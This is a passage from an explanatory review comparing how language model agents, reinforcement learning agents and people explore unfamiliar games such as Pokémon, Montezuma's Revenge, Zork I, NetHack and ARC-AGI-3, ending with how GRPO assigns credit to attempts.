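Claude Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026, and the post describes it as quicker than Opus 4.5 to notice that an approach was failing. It also corrected one false belief by checking a screenshot it had saved. In later Pokémon games, shops have blue roofs and the centers where players heal their team have red ones, so Opus 4.7 mistook a blue-roofed center for a shop. When it later found the real shop, it looked at the screenshot and worked out which building was the center. The tool for saving screenshots and several other parts of the harness were new, so the model alone doesn't explain the improvement.

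Joel Zhang ran a closer comparison in which two Gemini models played Pokémon Crystal. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”* reports that Gemini 3 Pro finished the game, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had earned 4 of the 16 badges.

In June 2026, ThePrint reported that Claude Fable 5 had completed Pokémon FireRed from screenshots alone, without maps, guides or data from inside the game. In a separate test, however, qingze's *The Brave Wanderer* found that the model's notes still contained prior knowledge. They mentioned Oak's Parcel, an item, 141 turns before the game showed it. This time the knowledge was correct. The belief that the guard wants Tea, which delayed Gemini for many hours in Pokémon Blue, would also have helped in FireRed, one of the remakes in which it is true.

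## Comparison with reinforcement learning agents on hard-exploration games

A language model can be misled by what it has read about a game, as happened in Pokémon Blue, but that reading also gives it a rough idea of what to do. Conventional reinforcement learning agents usually start without such knowledge and learn only from the game's rewards. The clearest comparisons between the two come from hard-exploration tasks, where rewards are so rare or misleading that random trial and error seldom finds them.

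If a reward requires 20 correct moves in a row, with four choices each time, an agent that moves at random would find it about once in 1.1 trillion (4²⁰) attempts. Until then, every attempt earns zero reward, so the agent has nothing to learn from.

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player crosses rooms full of traps to collect keys and treasure, and long sequences of precise moves earn no reward.

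NetHack is a dungeon game drawn in text characters. The player must descend more than 50 levels, take the Amulet of Yendor and carry it back to the surface. The dungeon is different in every game, a win can take tens of thousands of actions, and death is permanent.

Jericho is a collection of text adventure games, such as Zork I, in which the player types commands. Kim and Hwang (2025), in *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems*, calculate that Zork I's 697-word vocabulary and commands of up to five words allow about 1.64 × 10¹⁴ commands at each step, few of which make sense. The rewards are also a poor guide to which actions are useful. For example, taking a sword earns no points at the time, but the player needs it later to get past a troll.

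### How Go-Explore works

An ordinary agent that dies has to repeat its whole route before it can try anything new at the end of it. Go-Explore, which Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoids this by storing the states it reaches in an archive. It then repeats a cycle:

1. Choose a stored state, favoring those it has seldom visited.
2. Return to that state by restoring a saved copy of the game or replaying the actions that led there.
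3. Explore from it with random actions, and add any new states to the archive.

The chance of choosing state s depends on how often the agent has visited it:

P(s) ∝ 1 / visits(s)^α

With α = 1 and three stored states visited 1, 4 and 5 times, the agent chooses them 69%, 17% and 14% of the time. In the house with the hidden key, an agent that had reached the study only once would usually restart there.

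In the 20-move example, if the agent can save its position after every five correct moves, each five-move stretch takes about 4⁵ = 1,024 random attempts. All four stretches then take about 4,096 attempts instead of 1.1 trillion, provided the agent restarts from the right states.

The original version needed hand-designed rules for grouping similar screens and explored in a copy of the game with no randomness. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, May 2026) presented a search that needs neither. It runs many copies of a game in parallel, and each copy picks a random action and mostly holds it for 3 to 20 steps. When a copy loses a life, the program replaces it with a duplicate of the surviving copy that has the most points, breaking ties in favor of the one in the least familiar state. The search failed without this preference for unfamiliar states.

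The search only produces recordings of successful routes, so a second stage trains an agent to play. Training starts near the end of a recording and moves the starting point back as the agent improves. The trained agents averaged 196,312 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 43,791 for Go-Explore without game-specific knowledge. Three agents trained with exploration bonuses, which are extra rewards for reaching new states, had scored between 8,152 and about 14,500. The second stage used far more game frames than the search that found the rewards.

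Both methods make almost entirely random moves and succeed by choosing well where to restart. This requires an environment the program can reset to an earlier state, such as a game simulator. An agent that has already sent an email cannot return to the moment before it did so.

### Practice against prior knowledge

An ideal comparison would give both kinds of agent the same number of actions and the same prior knowledge. But researchers can't remove what a language model learned from its training text, and running a large one for 100 million steps would be extremely expensive. Published comparisons therefore usually give the reinforcement learning agent far more practice in the game and the language model agent far more prior knowledge.

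After their tests on bandits and grids, Sasso and colleagues tried GPT-4o on seven hard-exploration Atari games. At each turn, the model saw four recent frames and chose an action from a list. They compared its results with those of Rainbow, a standard reinforcement learning agent, at several points in Rainbow's training. The table shows five of the games and adds results for agents trained by Mhammedi and Cohan, who used a different setup.

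| Agent | Practice in the game | Knowledge at the start | Freeway | Gravitar | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall | Venture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | General training on text and images | 21 | 500 | 0 | −158 | 0 |
| Rainbow | 250,000 steps | None | 8 | 64 | 0 | −26 | 8 |
| Rainbow | 25 million steps | None | 32 | 2,405 | 544 | −7 | 1,513 |
| Search, then training | Over 100 million steps | What counts as failure | – | – | 196,312 | 101,972 | 6,436 |

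GPT-4o did well in games where the main difficulty was recognizing the objective. It recognized that it had to move up the screen to cross a road in Freeway and shoot at an enemy in Gravitar. Rainbow needed more than 250,000 training steps to match it in either game.

GPT-4o's score of zero on Montezuma's Revenge is weak evidence that it explores too little. It correctly identified the key as its target but couldn't time its movements well enough to reach it. The prompt also contained only the latest frames, so the model had no record of how it had died before.

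Newer models play Atari games better than chance. *AtariBench* (November 2026) tested nine models on 20 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had the best average ranks, and random play ranked near the bottom. Each run lasted only 30 seconds, which is too short to show whether the models would find distant rewards.

### Jericho in 1,000 actions

Timing isn't a problem in text adventures, because the game usually waits for a command. For the Jericho games, Kim and Hwang built GLoW, which combines the Go-Explore cycle with GPT-4.1 mini. GLoW keeps its five best trajectories, and the model uses them to estimate how much the agent has earned from each important state so far, and how much it might earn if it got past the obstacle that stopped it. GLoW then returns to a promising state and explores from it three times, for up to 50 actions each. Between attempts, the model compares them to work out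 which actions helped.

In the paper's example from Zork I, the agent reaches a cellar and fails against the troll. The model marks the cellar as promising despite the failure, and GLoW returns to it. Comparing several attempts then shows that taking the sword helps.

The table gives scores on five of the ten games. DRRN is a standard reinforcement learning agent, and XTX adds a version of Go-Explore and an exploration bonus. MC-DML searches a tree of possible moves, using a language model's suggestions as a guide. ReAct is the ordinary prompting method, and IGE is a simpler form of Go-Explore in which a language model chooses which earlier state to return to.

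| Agent | Knowledge at the start | Actions | Zork I | Deephome | Ludicorp | Enchanter | Pentari |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRRN | None | 1,000,000 | 32.6 | 1 | 13.8 | 20 | 27.2 |
| XTX | None | 800,000 | 103.4 | 77.7 | 78.8 | 52.0 | 49.6 |
| MC-DML | Language model | About 400,000 | 48.7 | 67.0 | 19.7 | 20 | 70.0 |
| ReAct | GPT-4.1 mini | 1,000 | 48.3 | 11.0 | 19.7 | 46.7 | 30.0 |
| IGE | GPT-4.1 mini | 1,000 | 44.3 | 71.3 | 28.3 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
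| GLoW | GPT-4.1 mini | 1,000 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 73.7 | 61.7 | 30.0 |

GLoW came close to XTX's scores on Deephome and Ludicorp with 1/800 as many actions, and scored higher than XTX on Enchanter. It scored well below XTX on Zork I. ReAct, IGE and GLoW all scored exactly 30 in every run on Pentari, which suggests that they all got stuck at the same obstacle.

The gap between ReAct and IGE on Deephome may be due more to the harness than to the model. ReAct spent its 1,000 actions on 20 separate games of 50 actions, so it could never get further than 50 moves from the start. IGE used the same model and the same number of actions but could continue from a stored state. However, the same change did not improve results on Zork I.

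Too many attempts from one state can also lower the score. On Ludicorp, GLoW scored 34.0 with one attempt per state, 73.7 with three and 53.3 with five. With five, it was guaranteed only three choices of a new state before it ran out of actions.

The comparison with reinforcement learning is slightly biased in GLoW's favor. GLoW's score is the highest it reached at any point, which measures discovery better than it measures reliable play. The 1,000-action limit also seems to exclude the actions GLoW replayed to return to a state, since the paper's formula divides the whole budget among new attempts. Counting them would hardly narrow the several-hundredfold gap.

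Every agent also received a list of valid commands, which removed most of the difficulty of Jericho's vocabulary. Earlier studies reported scores near zero for language model agents on these games. Kim and Hwang attribute their better baselines to giving the models that list while still having them write their own commands. Prior knowledge may account for more of the result, because Zork I is famous and GPT-4.1 mini was probably trained on walkthroughs of it.

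### The ARC-AGI-3 preview

Unfamiliar games reduce that advantage. In July 2025, ARC Prize released three preview games from ARC-AGI-3 and held a 30-day competition scored on three other, private games. StochasticGoose, a small neural network, won. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports each entry's results, including the number of levels completed per 1,000 actions.

| Entry | Method | Score | Levels completed | Actions | Levels per 1,000 actions |
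|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Small network | 12.58% | 18 | 255,964 | 0.07 |
| Fluxonian | Language model with a special-purpose programming language | 8.04% | 5 | 11,890 | 0.42 |
| Blind Squirrel | Graph of states and a small network | 6.71% | 13 | 109,108 | 0.12 |
| Play Zero Agent | Random actions and a language model | 4.37% | 5 | 7,226 | 0.69 |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Graph of states | 3.64% | 12 | 278,158 | 0.04 |

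StochasticGoose learned to predict which actions would change the screen and chose those more often. In the game vc33, it made nearly 350 clicks with no result before it learned which parts of the screen responded. Blind Squirrel built a graph of the states it had reached and stopped trying actions that led back to earlier states or did nothing.

These agents completed many more levels than the entries with language models, but they took far more actions. The score rewards completing levels in few actions, which is why Fluxonian scored higher than Blind Squirrel, even though Blind Squirrel officially placed second. The last column probably favors the language model entries, because an agent that stops early has attempted only the early levels, which tend to be easier.

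The design of some games also helped the winner. ARC Prize found that random search worked too well on them and planned to make later games more resistant to it. The ranking has since reversed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that preserves its reasoning between requests.

### NetHack from BALROG to a win

Progress on NetHack has been just as fast. BALROG, a set of game tests by Paglieri and colleagues, scores a NetHack run by its progression, which is how often human players who reached the same deepest dungeon level and highest experience level went on to win. A score of 20% therefore means that about a fifth of comparable human games ended in a win, not that the agent completed a fifth of the game.

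BALROG's own agent sees only the last 16 observations and has no tools. It also has to choose every small movement, so it spends most of a long game walking. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, September 2026) measured the effect of these low-level controls by giving 14 models a library of 78 coded skills, such as exploring a level or fighting an adjacent monster. GPT-5 reached dungeon level 4 in 84% of games with the skills, but in only 3% with single commands. The model's knowledge was the same in both cases, so much of its apparent failure to explore came from having to issue single commands.

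| Agent | Knowledge and tools | Play | NetHack result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 models | Single commands | No practice | 0.69% progression on average |
| The same 14 models | 78 coded skills | No practice | 1.98% on average |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 78 coded skills | After 264 training updates | 4.36% on average |
| PRO-LONG | Searchable log of the whole run | One game of up to 20,000 actions | 25.7% in the best game |
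| PRO-LONG | Log kept between games | Up to five games in a row | 40.8% in the best game |
| GPT-6 Astra | The game's source code and a harness it built | Third attempt, 37,140 turns | Won |

Cupiał and colleagues obtained the Qwen result by using reinforcement learning to train the small language model on changes in the game's score. Training helped less without the skills, raising average progression from 0.29% to only 1.94%. An agent that takes single steps seldom reaches the deeper levels, so its training includes little experience of them.

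PRO-LONG (Fox, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) gives a coding agent a complete log of its observations and actions, which the agent can search with its own programs. The best earlier published game had reached 20.6%. The 40.8% figure is harder to interpret because the five games used the same random seed, so the agent could apply what it had learned about that particular dungeon. The best of five games would also usually beat a single game.

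On 21 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra won NetHack on a public server. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, describes this as the first recorded win by a language model agent. In January, Kenny had built a harness by hand and watched several models struggle with it. Astra wrote its own harness, including code for routine tasks and files for its notes, and nearly won on its first attempt.

Astra's win does not measure how well it explores an unknown game, because it could read the source code. It also played a dwarven Valkyrie, one of the easier characters. But it had to explore a new dungeon and survive for 37,140 turns, which models with the same general knowledge had failed to do.

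### Mazes and a random walk

A random walk is a useful baseline because it uses no prior knowledge and doesn't learn. In July 2026, *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (Potapov, 2026) compared one with four small language models. The agent has to find a key, open a treasure chest and reach the exit. It doesn't see the maze and learns about it only from messages, such as a notice that a wall blocks the way. Some mazes also have rivers that carry the agent along and pits that move it elsewhere.

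In one group of 3×3 mazes without rivers or pits, the random walk succeeded 24.3% of the time within 70 steps, compared with 79% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 65% for GPT-5 Mini. With a limit of 35 steps, the success rates fell to 4.5% for the random walk, 43% for Gemini and 37% for GPT-5 Mini. The models' relative advantage over the random walk was therefore larger under the shorter limit.

GPT-4o Mini did worse than the random walk in all seven groups of mazes. Although it can't learn where the walls are, a random walk never gets stuck following a bad plan. In the largest mazes (5×4, with both rivers and pits), none of the four models did better than the random walk's 3.2% within 200 steps.

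Stronger models did better on those mazes. Over a small number of runs, GPT-5.5 succeeded about 30% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 40%. Asking them to write notes before each action raised this to 60% and 70%, so they had been missing conclusions they could draw from observations already in their history. Taking notes did not help the smaller models.

### Coverage, learning per action and rare rewards

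When steps take little compute, reinforcement learning and search agents probably cover more states than language model agents. The evidence is indirect, because none of these studies compares how many states each kind of agent reaches in the same number of steps. On the grid where language models kept revisiting squares, Sasso and colleagues found that a reinforcement learning agent with memory eventually learned to solve the task. The Atari search also had a systematic way of moving toward unfamiliar states, which an ordinary language model agent lacks.

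Language model agents make much more progress per action than reinforcement learning agents, at least where their prior knowledge applies. Cornelisse (2026), in *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, trained a reinforcement learning agent from scratch on Craftax, another game of crafting and dungeons, and it earned 71% of the maximum return after 20 billion steps. On Jericho, the language model agent GLoW needed only 1,000 actions to compete with reinforcement learning agents that had taken hundreds of thousands.

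But an agent may need few actions because it already knows the answer, rather than because it learns a lot from each one. In *MineExplorer*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations using Minecraft, an open-ended building and survival game. They discarded tasks that depend on Minecraft's peculiar rules and combined the rest into longer tasks, without telling the agent every necessary step. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 77.7% of the single-step tasks but only 23.9% of those with two to four steps. If it had completed each step 77.7% of the time, it would have finished even the four-step tasks in about 36% of attempts. Having to discover the missing steps probably explains some of the shortfall.

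*Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (November 2026) found a similar weakness. Two recent frontier models solved 18 of 100 mazes, but none that contained a switch. They handled long routes better than three earlier models but still struggled to discover what an object did.

When rewards are rare, which kind of agent does better depends on whether it already knows where the reward is. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, October 2026) describes four agents given the single goal of defeating the Ender Dragon. This requires a long series of steps across three worlds, including finding an underground stronghold and destroying ten crystals. The agents succeeded after 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. Random play would almost never complete all the steps, but the model had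 probably read about every one of them. The agents' deaths were also temporary, so they could try again without starting over.

Without such knowledge, the best results come from searches that can return to earlier states, as on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall. The two approaches can also be combined. *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, November 2026) describes a system from the software-testing company Antithesis in which AI agents specify part of a strategy and an automated search fills in the rest. The system finds a winning path within five minutes on nearly 80% of NetHack seeds. Unlike Astra, which had to win in a single life, a search can discard its failures along the way.

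## Comparison with humans in unfamiliar environments

People have written at length about NetHack, Minecraft and Zork I, so a model that does well in them may be relying on text about them in its training data. A fair comparison with people requires games that are new to both the people and the model. Even in a new game, people draw on years of experience with objects, obstacles and other games, so a language model is more comparable to them than to a reinforcement learning agent that starts with no prior knowledge.

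*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) was an early comparison of models and people. It used Little Alchemy 2, a game in which the player starts with a few elements, such as fire and water, and combines them to discover hundreds more. Most of the models discovered fewer elements than people did, but OpenAI's reasoning model o1 discovered more. The weaker models mainly tried combinations they were uncertain about, while people also favored elements that were likely to lead to further discoveries. However, the game is only partly unfamiliar, because players can use everyday knowledge to guess, for example, that fire and water make steam.

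### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 removes most of that help. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games, of which 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and 55 are fully private. The foundation tests commercial models on the semi-private games and uses the fully private ones for its competition.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, they can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. They get no instructions about what the keys do, which objects matter or how to win. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help.

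The designers kept letters, numbers, recognizable objects and conventions such as green meaning "go" out of the games. Players can rely only on basic ideas, for example that objects persist, that shapes can be symmetrical and that some characters pursue goals. The designers also checked the games for overlap, and considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

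The first level teaches the basic controls and is easy enough that random play sometimes completes it. Later levels combine several mechanics. Random search had worked too well on the preview games in 2025, so the designers required that random play not complete any later level within a million steps.

### How ARC Prize tested people

ARC Prize invited members of the public to a testing center in San Francisco, without selecting them for puzzle skills. Participants were paid $115–140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game. Staff prompted them to finish after 20 minutes, and the attempt ended after 30. 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. ARC Prize excluded sessions in which people rushed through the games with little effort.

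A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two people had completed every level. If fewer did, the developers watched replays to see where players got stuck, then revised the game or dropped it. Some of the human lead at launch therefore came from how ARC Prize chose the games.

### Scoring a level

The score compares the agent's number of actions with a human baseline:

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

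S is the score for one level, h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the agent took. An unfinished level scores zero. Reasoning and tool calls that don't affect the game are free. (The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* squares the 1.15 as well, which would allow 132%, but the accompanying text gives 115% as the maximum.)

Suppose the baseline for a level is 10 actions:

| Agent's actions | h/a | Level score |
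|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2 | 4% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 10 | 1 | 100% |
| 8 | 1.25 | 115% (156% before the cap) |

To save money, ARC Prize stops an official run when the agent has used five times the baseline on a level. This has little effect on the agent's score, because finishing any later would earn less than 4%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last, for a total of 15. An agent that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%. An agent that completes all five but takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. A further cap prevents unusually fast play on some levels from making up for levels the agent didn't complete.

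The baseline has changed once. At the launch in March 2026, it was the number of actions the second-best player took on each level, and a level could score no more than 100%. In April, ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median number of actions among people who completed the level, and raised the cap to 115%. If five people finished a level in 20, 24, 30, 42 and 60 actions, the baseline would be 24 under the old rule and 30 under the new one.

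ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that an unlucky early choice in one game could make it impossible to match the second-best player. The changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point, so they don't account for the much larger gains later in the year.

### Why the average person did not score 100%

ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people solved each one. The figure is 100% because ARC Prize left out games that didn't meet this requirement. It doesn't mean that a typical person can solve every game. All ten people who tried the public game r11l solved it, but only 2 of 14 solved bp35. ARC Prize's figures for the 25 public games add up to 342 attempts, and people completed every level in 145 of them (42%).

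To score 100%, a player has to complete every level and, on average, do so about as efficiently as the median person who completed it. Many people gave up partway through or used more actions than the median. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* used ARC Prize's gameplay logs to estimate that the average tester scored 48%. OpenAI has an interest in how its models compare with people, but the estimate is plausible because fewer than half of the attempts completed the game.

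The average tester scored 48% on the public games, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness. The model's better-known score of 7.8% comes from the semi-private games. These are harder for people too, so the average person would probably score below 48% on them.

### From below 1% to 100%

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, the highest of the four leading models tested. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in early July, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 later that month. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning between requests.

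GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, is the first model listed at 100%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the December results, gives scores from both harnesses for several models:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
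| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The results page doesn't label its harnesses, but the 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 presumably comes from the harness that preserves reasoning, because it is far above the model's standard score.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news stories compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an eightfold increase in about two months.

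Only the strongest language model agents now match people on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model released in October, scored 2.8%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 10.1% in September.

Smaller models can do much better with a system built for these games. ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 competition on December 4. All the winning entries are open source and run without internet access. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with a score of 72.56%. The same team had won the 2025 preview with StochasticGoose.

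*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. The agent runs a compressed version of the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on a single graphics card. It tests its guesses about a game's rules with short batches of actions, then records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful programs in files. It has no separately learned policy for exploring. Frieder credits many design and training choices working together, so the abstract gives no estimate of how much the written record contributed.

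### What Astra's action counts show

GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels when run at its highest reasoning setting on the harness that preserves reasoning. In that setup, it used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected that a model able to solve the games might still need many more actions than a person.

For comparison, a randomly chosen person who completed a level would beat the median only about half the time. The baseline leaves out everyone who failed the level, so people who wandered around without finding the solution don't inflate the result. But the comparison is with the median player, so it doesn't show that Astra beat the fastest people.

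The benchmark's score doesn't reflect most of this lead. Each level's score is capped at 115%, which an agent reaches by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, so using half as many doesn't raise the score further. Scores near 100% therefore can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra or a later model has become even more efficient.

An agent can save actions by learning the rules from fewer tests or by carrying out its plan more directly once it knows them. *ARC-AGI-3* includes a way to estimate the difference for people, by comparing the best first attempt at a level with the shortest route for someone who already knows the rules. ARC Prize has not published a similar breakdown for Astra, but it describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern among leading models, in which a model that understands a game's mechanics usually completes it about as efficiently as people do. If so, the models that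 failed in the spring mostly lacked the right explanation of the game, which fits the earlier analysis of replays.

Astra kept compact notes on the positions of objects, the rules and its unfinished plans. One entry reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In a separate test where it could also run code, it wrote a program to navigate a maze with guards, then added others for combat and the guards' patrols. It also wrote one to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. The human testers had no code tools or scratch pad, but Astra didn't use code tools for its 96% result either.

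Astra could also think for any length of time before each move, since only actions were counted. Running it on the 55 semi-private games cost $17,332, or about $315 per game. Human players cost ARC Prize about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Their $5 reward depended only on solving the game, so they might have planned more carefully and clicked less if each click had cost them money.

Practice may also explain part of the result. Astra had not seen the semi-private games, but developers can train models on the public ones or on generated imitations. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that such training probably affected scores on the two earlier ARC tests. For example, a Gemini 3 model used the tests' numbering of colors although its prompt had not mentioned it. The foundation made the private games different from the public ones to limit this advantage.

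### What fixed rules and goals leave out

ARC Prize acknowledges that its games are deterministic and that their rules and goals are fixed. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, so one well-chosen test can settle a question. Astra's results therefore don't show that it would do well in a bandit task with noisy rewards.

The ARC-AGI-3 games also test how players handle stale beliefs only in a limited way, because nothing changes unless the player acts. An assistant may learn in passing that something it was told months ago is no longer true. In the 2025 bandit experiment with drifting rewards, people had lower regret than all the models. Newer models may have closed that gap, but success on ARC-AGI-3 would not show that they have.

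The games can also always be won. The standard prompt describes the task as a game and winning as the goal, which implies that further searching can succeed. Someone looking for the cause of a software fault or for a new drug has no such assurance and has to decide when to give up. Mistakes in the games also lead to, at most, some extra actions or a restart.

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will focus on tasks that require inventing new ideas.

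### Learning over repeated attempts

ARC-AGI-3 gives people one attempt at each game. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, October 2026) instead tested how much players improve when they can start again. It introduced 20 text-based games with hidden rules, some of which contradict common sense. In one, the player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch, while working hard has no effect. Each player had ten attempts at each of the five hardest games and five at each of the others.

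Li and colleagues had 21 to 30 college students play each game and paid extra for the highest scores. The students could not use code or AI tools, while most of the models ran in OpenCode, a harness that gives them a command line and files. Scores are relative to a reference value of 100, which is the highest possible score in 14 of the games. The hardest games count three times as much as the others.

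| Players | Peak score | Average over all attempts | Gain per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human record for each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 7.33 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 6.59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 5.22 |
| Best three human records for each game | 79.1 | 50.1 | 5.54 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | 5.88 |
| All human players | 43.6 | 31.2 | 2.72 |
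| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | 1.83 |

For each game in the top row, the researchers picked the student with the highest peak, so the row combines up to 20 different people. The models' peaks are averages over three runs. Peaks of 40, 60 and 80 would therefore give a model a score of 60, but the best human record would be 80 if three students had those same peaks.

This selection could easily account for the four-point lead over Opus 5.5. The average student's best score was 43.6, far below that of every model in OpenCode except GPT-5 Mini. Opus 5.5 also had a higher average over all attempts than even the selected students, so it played well more consistently.

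Some people found better strategies than the models usually did. The best students did better than Opus 5.5 in GemForge, where players combine ingredients into increasingly valuable gems, and in Grapevine, where players work out a network of influences. Opus 5.5 did better in RedEye, where players must carry out the steps of a long rescue in the right order, and in Model Auditor, where players work out how a hidden machine calculates its outputs.

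### Whether people explore more

Li and colleagues suggest that people did better because they varied their strategies more. They measured how similar the actions in one attempt were to those in the next:

similarity = 2M / (|a| + |b|)

Here |a| and |b| are the numbers of actions in the two attempts, and M is the number of actions in matching stretches. If attempts of 20 and 30 actions have 15 actions in matching stretches, the similarity is 30/50 = 0.6. In games that stayed the same from one attempt to the next, the similarity averaged 0.54 for people and 0.66 for agents.

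After their score fell, people reached a new personal best on the next attempt in 13 of 39 cases (33%), and agents did so in 52 of 238 (22%).

Both differences are weaker evidence than they appear. The human figures come only from the three students with the highest peaks in each game. A student who recovers from a setback with a new best is more likely to be among those three, so this selection tends to raise the human recovery rate. There are also only 39 human cases, and even if they were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance more than one time in ten.

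The agents in this comparison all used Claude Opus 5, with six different ways of remembering earlier attempts. Opus 5.5 was not tested. One of the six kept no memory between attempts, which probably raised the agents' average similarity, because an agent that cannot remember its last attempt has no reason to try something different. Repetition can also be sensible, since an agent that has found the best plan should keep using it. Li and colleagues caution that the measure doesn't show whether a player is exploring well.

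Individual runs give clearer examples of agents that stopped exploring too early. In one GemForge run, Opus 5 in OpenCode failed to combine two third-tier gems and noted that it should never combine gems of that tier. It then treated its list of recipes as complete and kept repeating a plan worth 426 points, although the best possible score is 791.

People also stopped exploring in Model Auditor, where players can test a hidden machine before they predict its outputs. Over five attempts, one of the two students with the highest peak scores ran 40, 17, 17, 1 and 0 tests, and the other ran 17, 40, 0, 0 and 0. Opus 5 instead wrote programs to search for the machine's formula and to check whether any other formula fit the evidence, and it scored 100 on its last two attempts in that run. Testing takes much less effort for an agent that can write code than for a student working by hand, so this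 may not reflect a difference in curiosity.

Other failures had little to do with exploration. In Haunted Inn, the player assigns guests to rooms without breaking certain taboos. Opus 5 listed the relevant taboos correctly, but it gave each guest the first safe room, which left no safe room for a later guest. On its next attempt, it reserved rooms for the guests with the fewest options.

Half of the games changed their characters, objects or layouts between attempts but kept the same rules. This shows whether an agent has learned a rule or only remembers what worked. In one such game, Poisoner, the player serves dishes to a king with hidden tastes. In one run, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at every banquet in three of its five attempts, although the king had rejected dishes in that position. Opus 5 inferred the king's tastes by comparing the accepted and rejected dishes, then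 used them to choose from new menus.

Across these games, Opus 5 gained 4.10 points per attempt when the situation stayed the same and 3.51 when it changed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the gain fell from 4.90 to 2.23. Sonnet therefore learned faster than Opus in a fixed situation, but less of what it learned was useful in a new one.

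## Training rewards and exploration bonuses

The agents in *Learn2Play Bench* improved between attempts while their parameters stayed fixed. Reinforcement learning changes the parameters, and what the model learns about exploring depends on the reward. Most training gives a reward only for success at the task, so an action that uncovers useful information gets no reward unless the same run succeeds.

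### How GRPO scores an attempt

Many developers train agents with GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematics problems. The model makes a group of n attempts at the same task, and each attempt i earns a reward rᵢ. The method then calculates an advantage for each attempt:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

The standard deviation, std, measures how widely the rewards in the group vary. Training makes the words in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Most versions also penalize the model for moving too far from its original behavior.

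Suppose an agent searches the house eight times and finds the key once, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 2.65, and each failed attempt gets −0.38.

Every word and action in an attempt gets the same advantage. If the successful agent pulled the locked drawer three times on its way to the key, training reinforces those pulls too. If another agent reached the study but ran out of steps, training discourages opening the study door. Over many groups these errors partly cancel out, because agents that succeed should open that door more often than agents that fail.

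### When every attempt fails

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The group teaches the model nothing about the task, however much the attempts differed. The same happens when all eight succeed. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, give the chance of a group with mixed results:

P(mixed) = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

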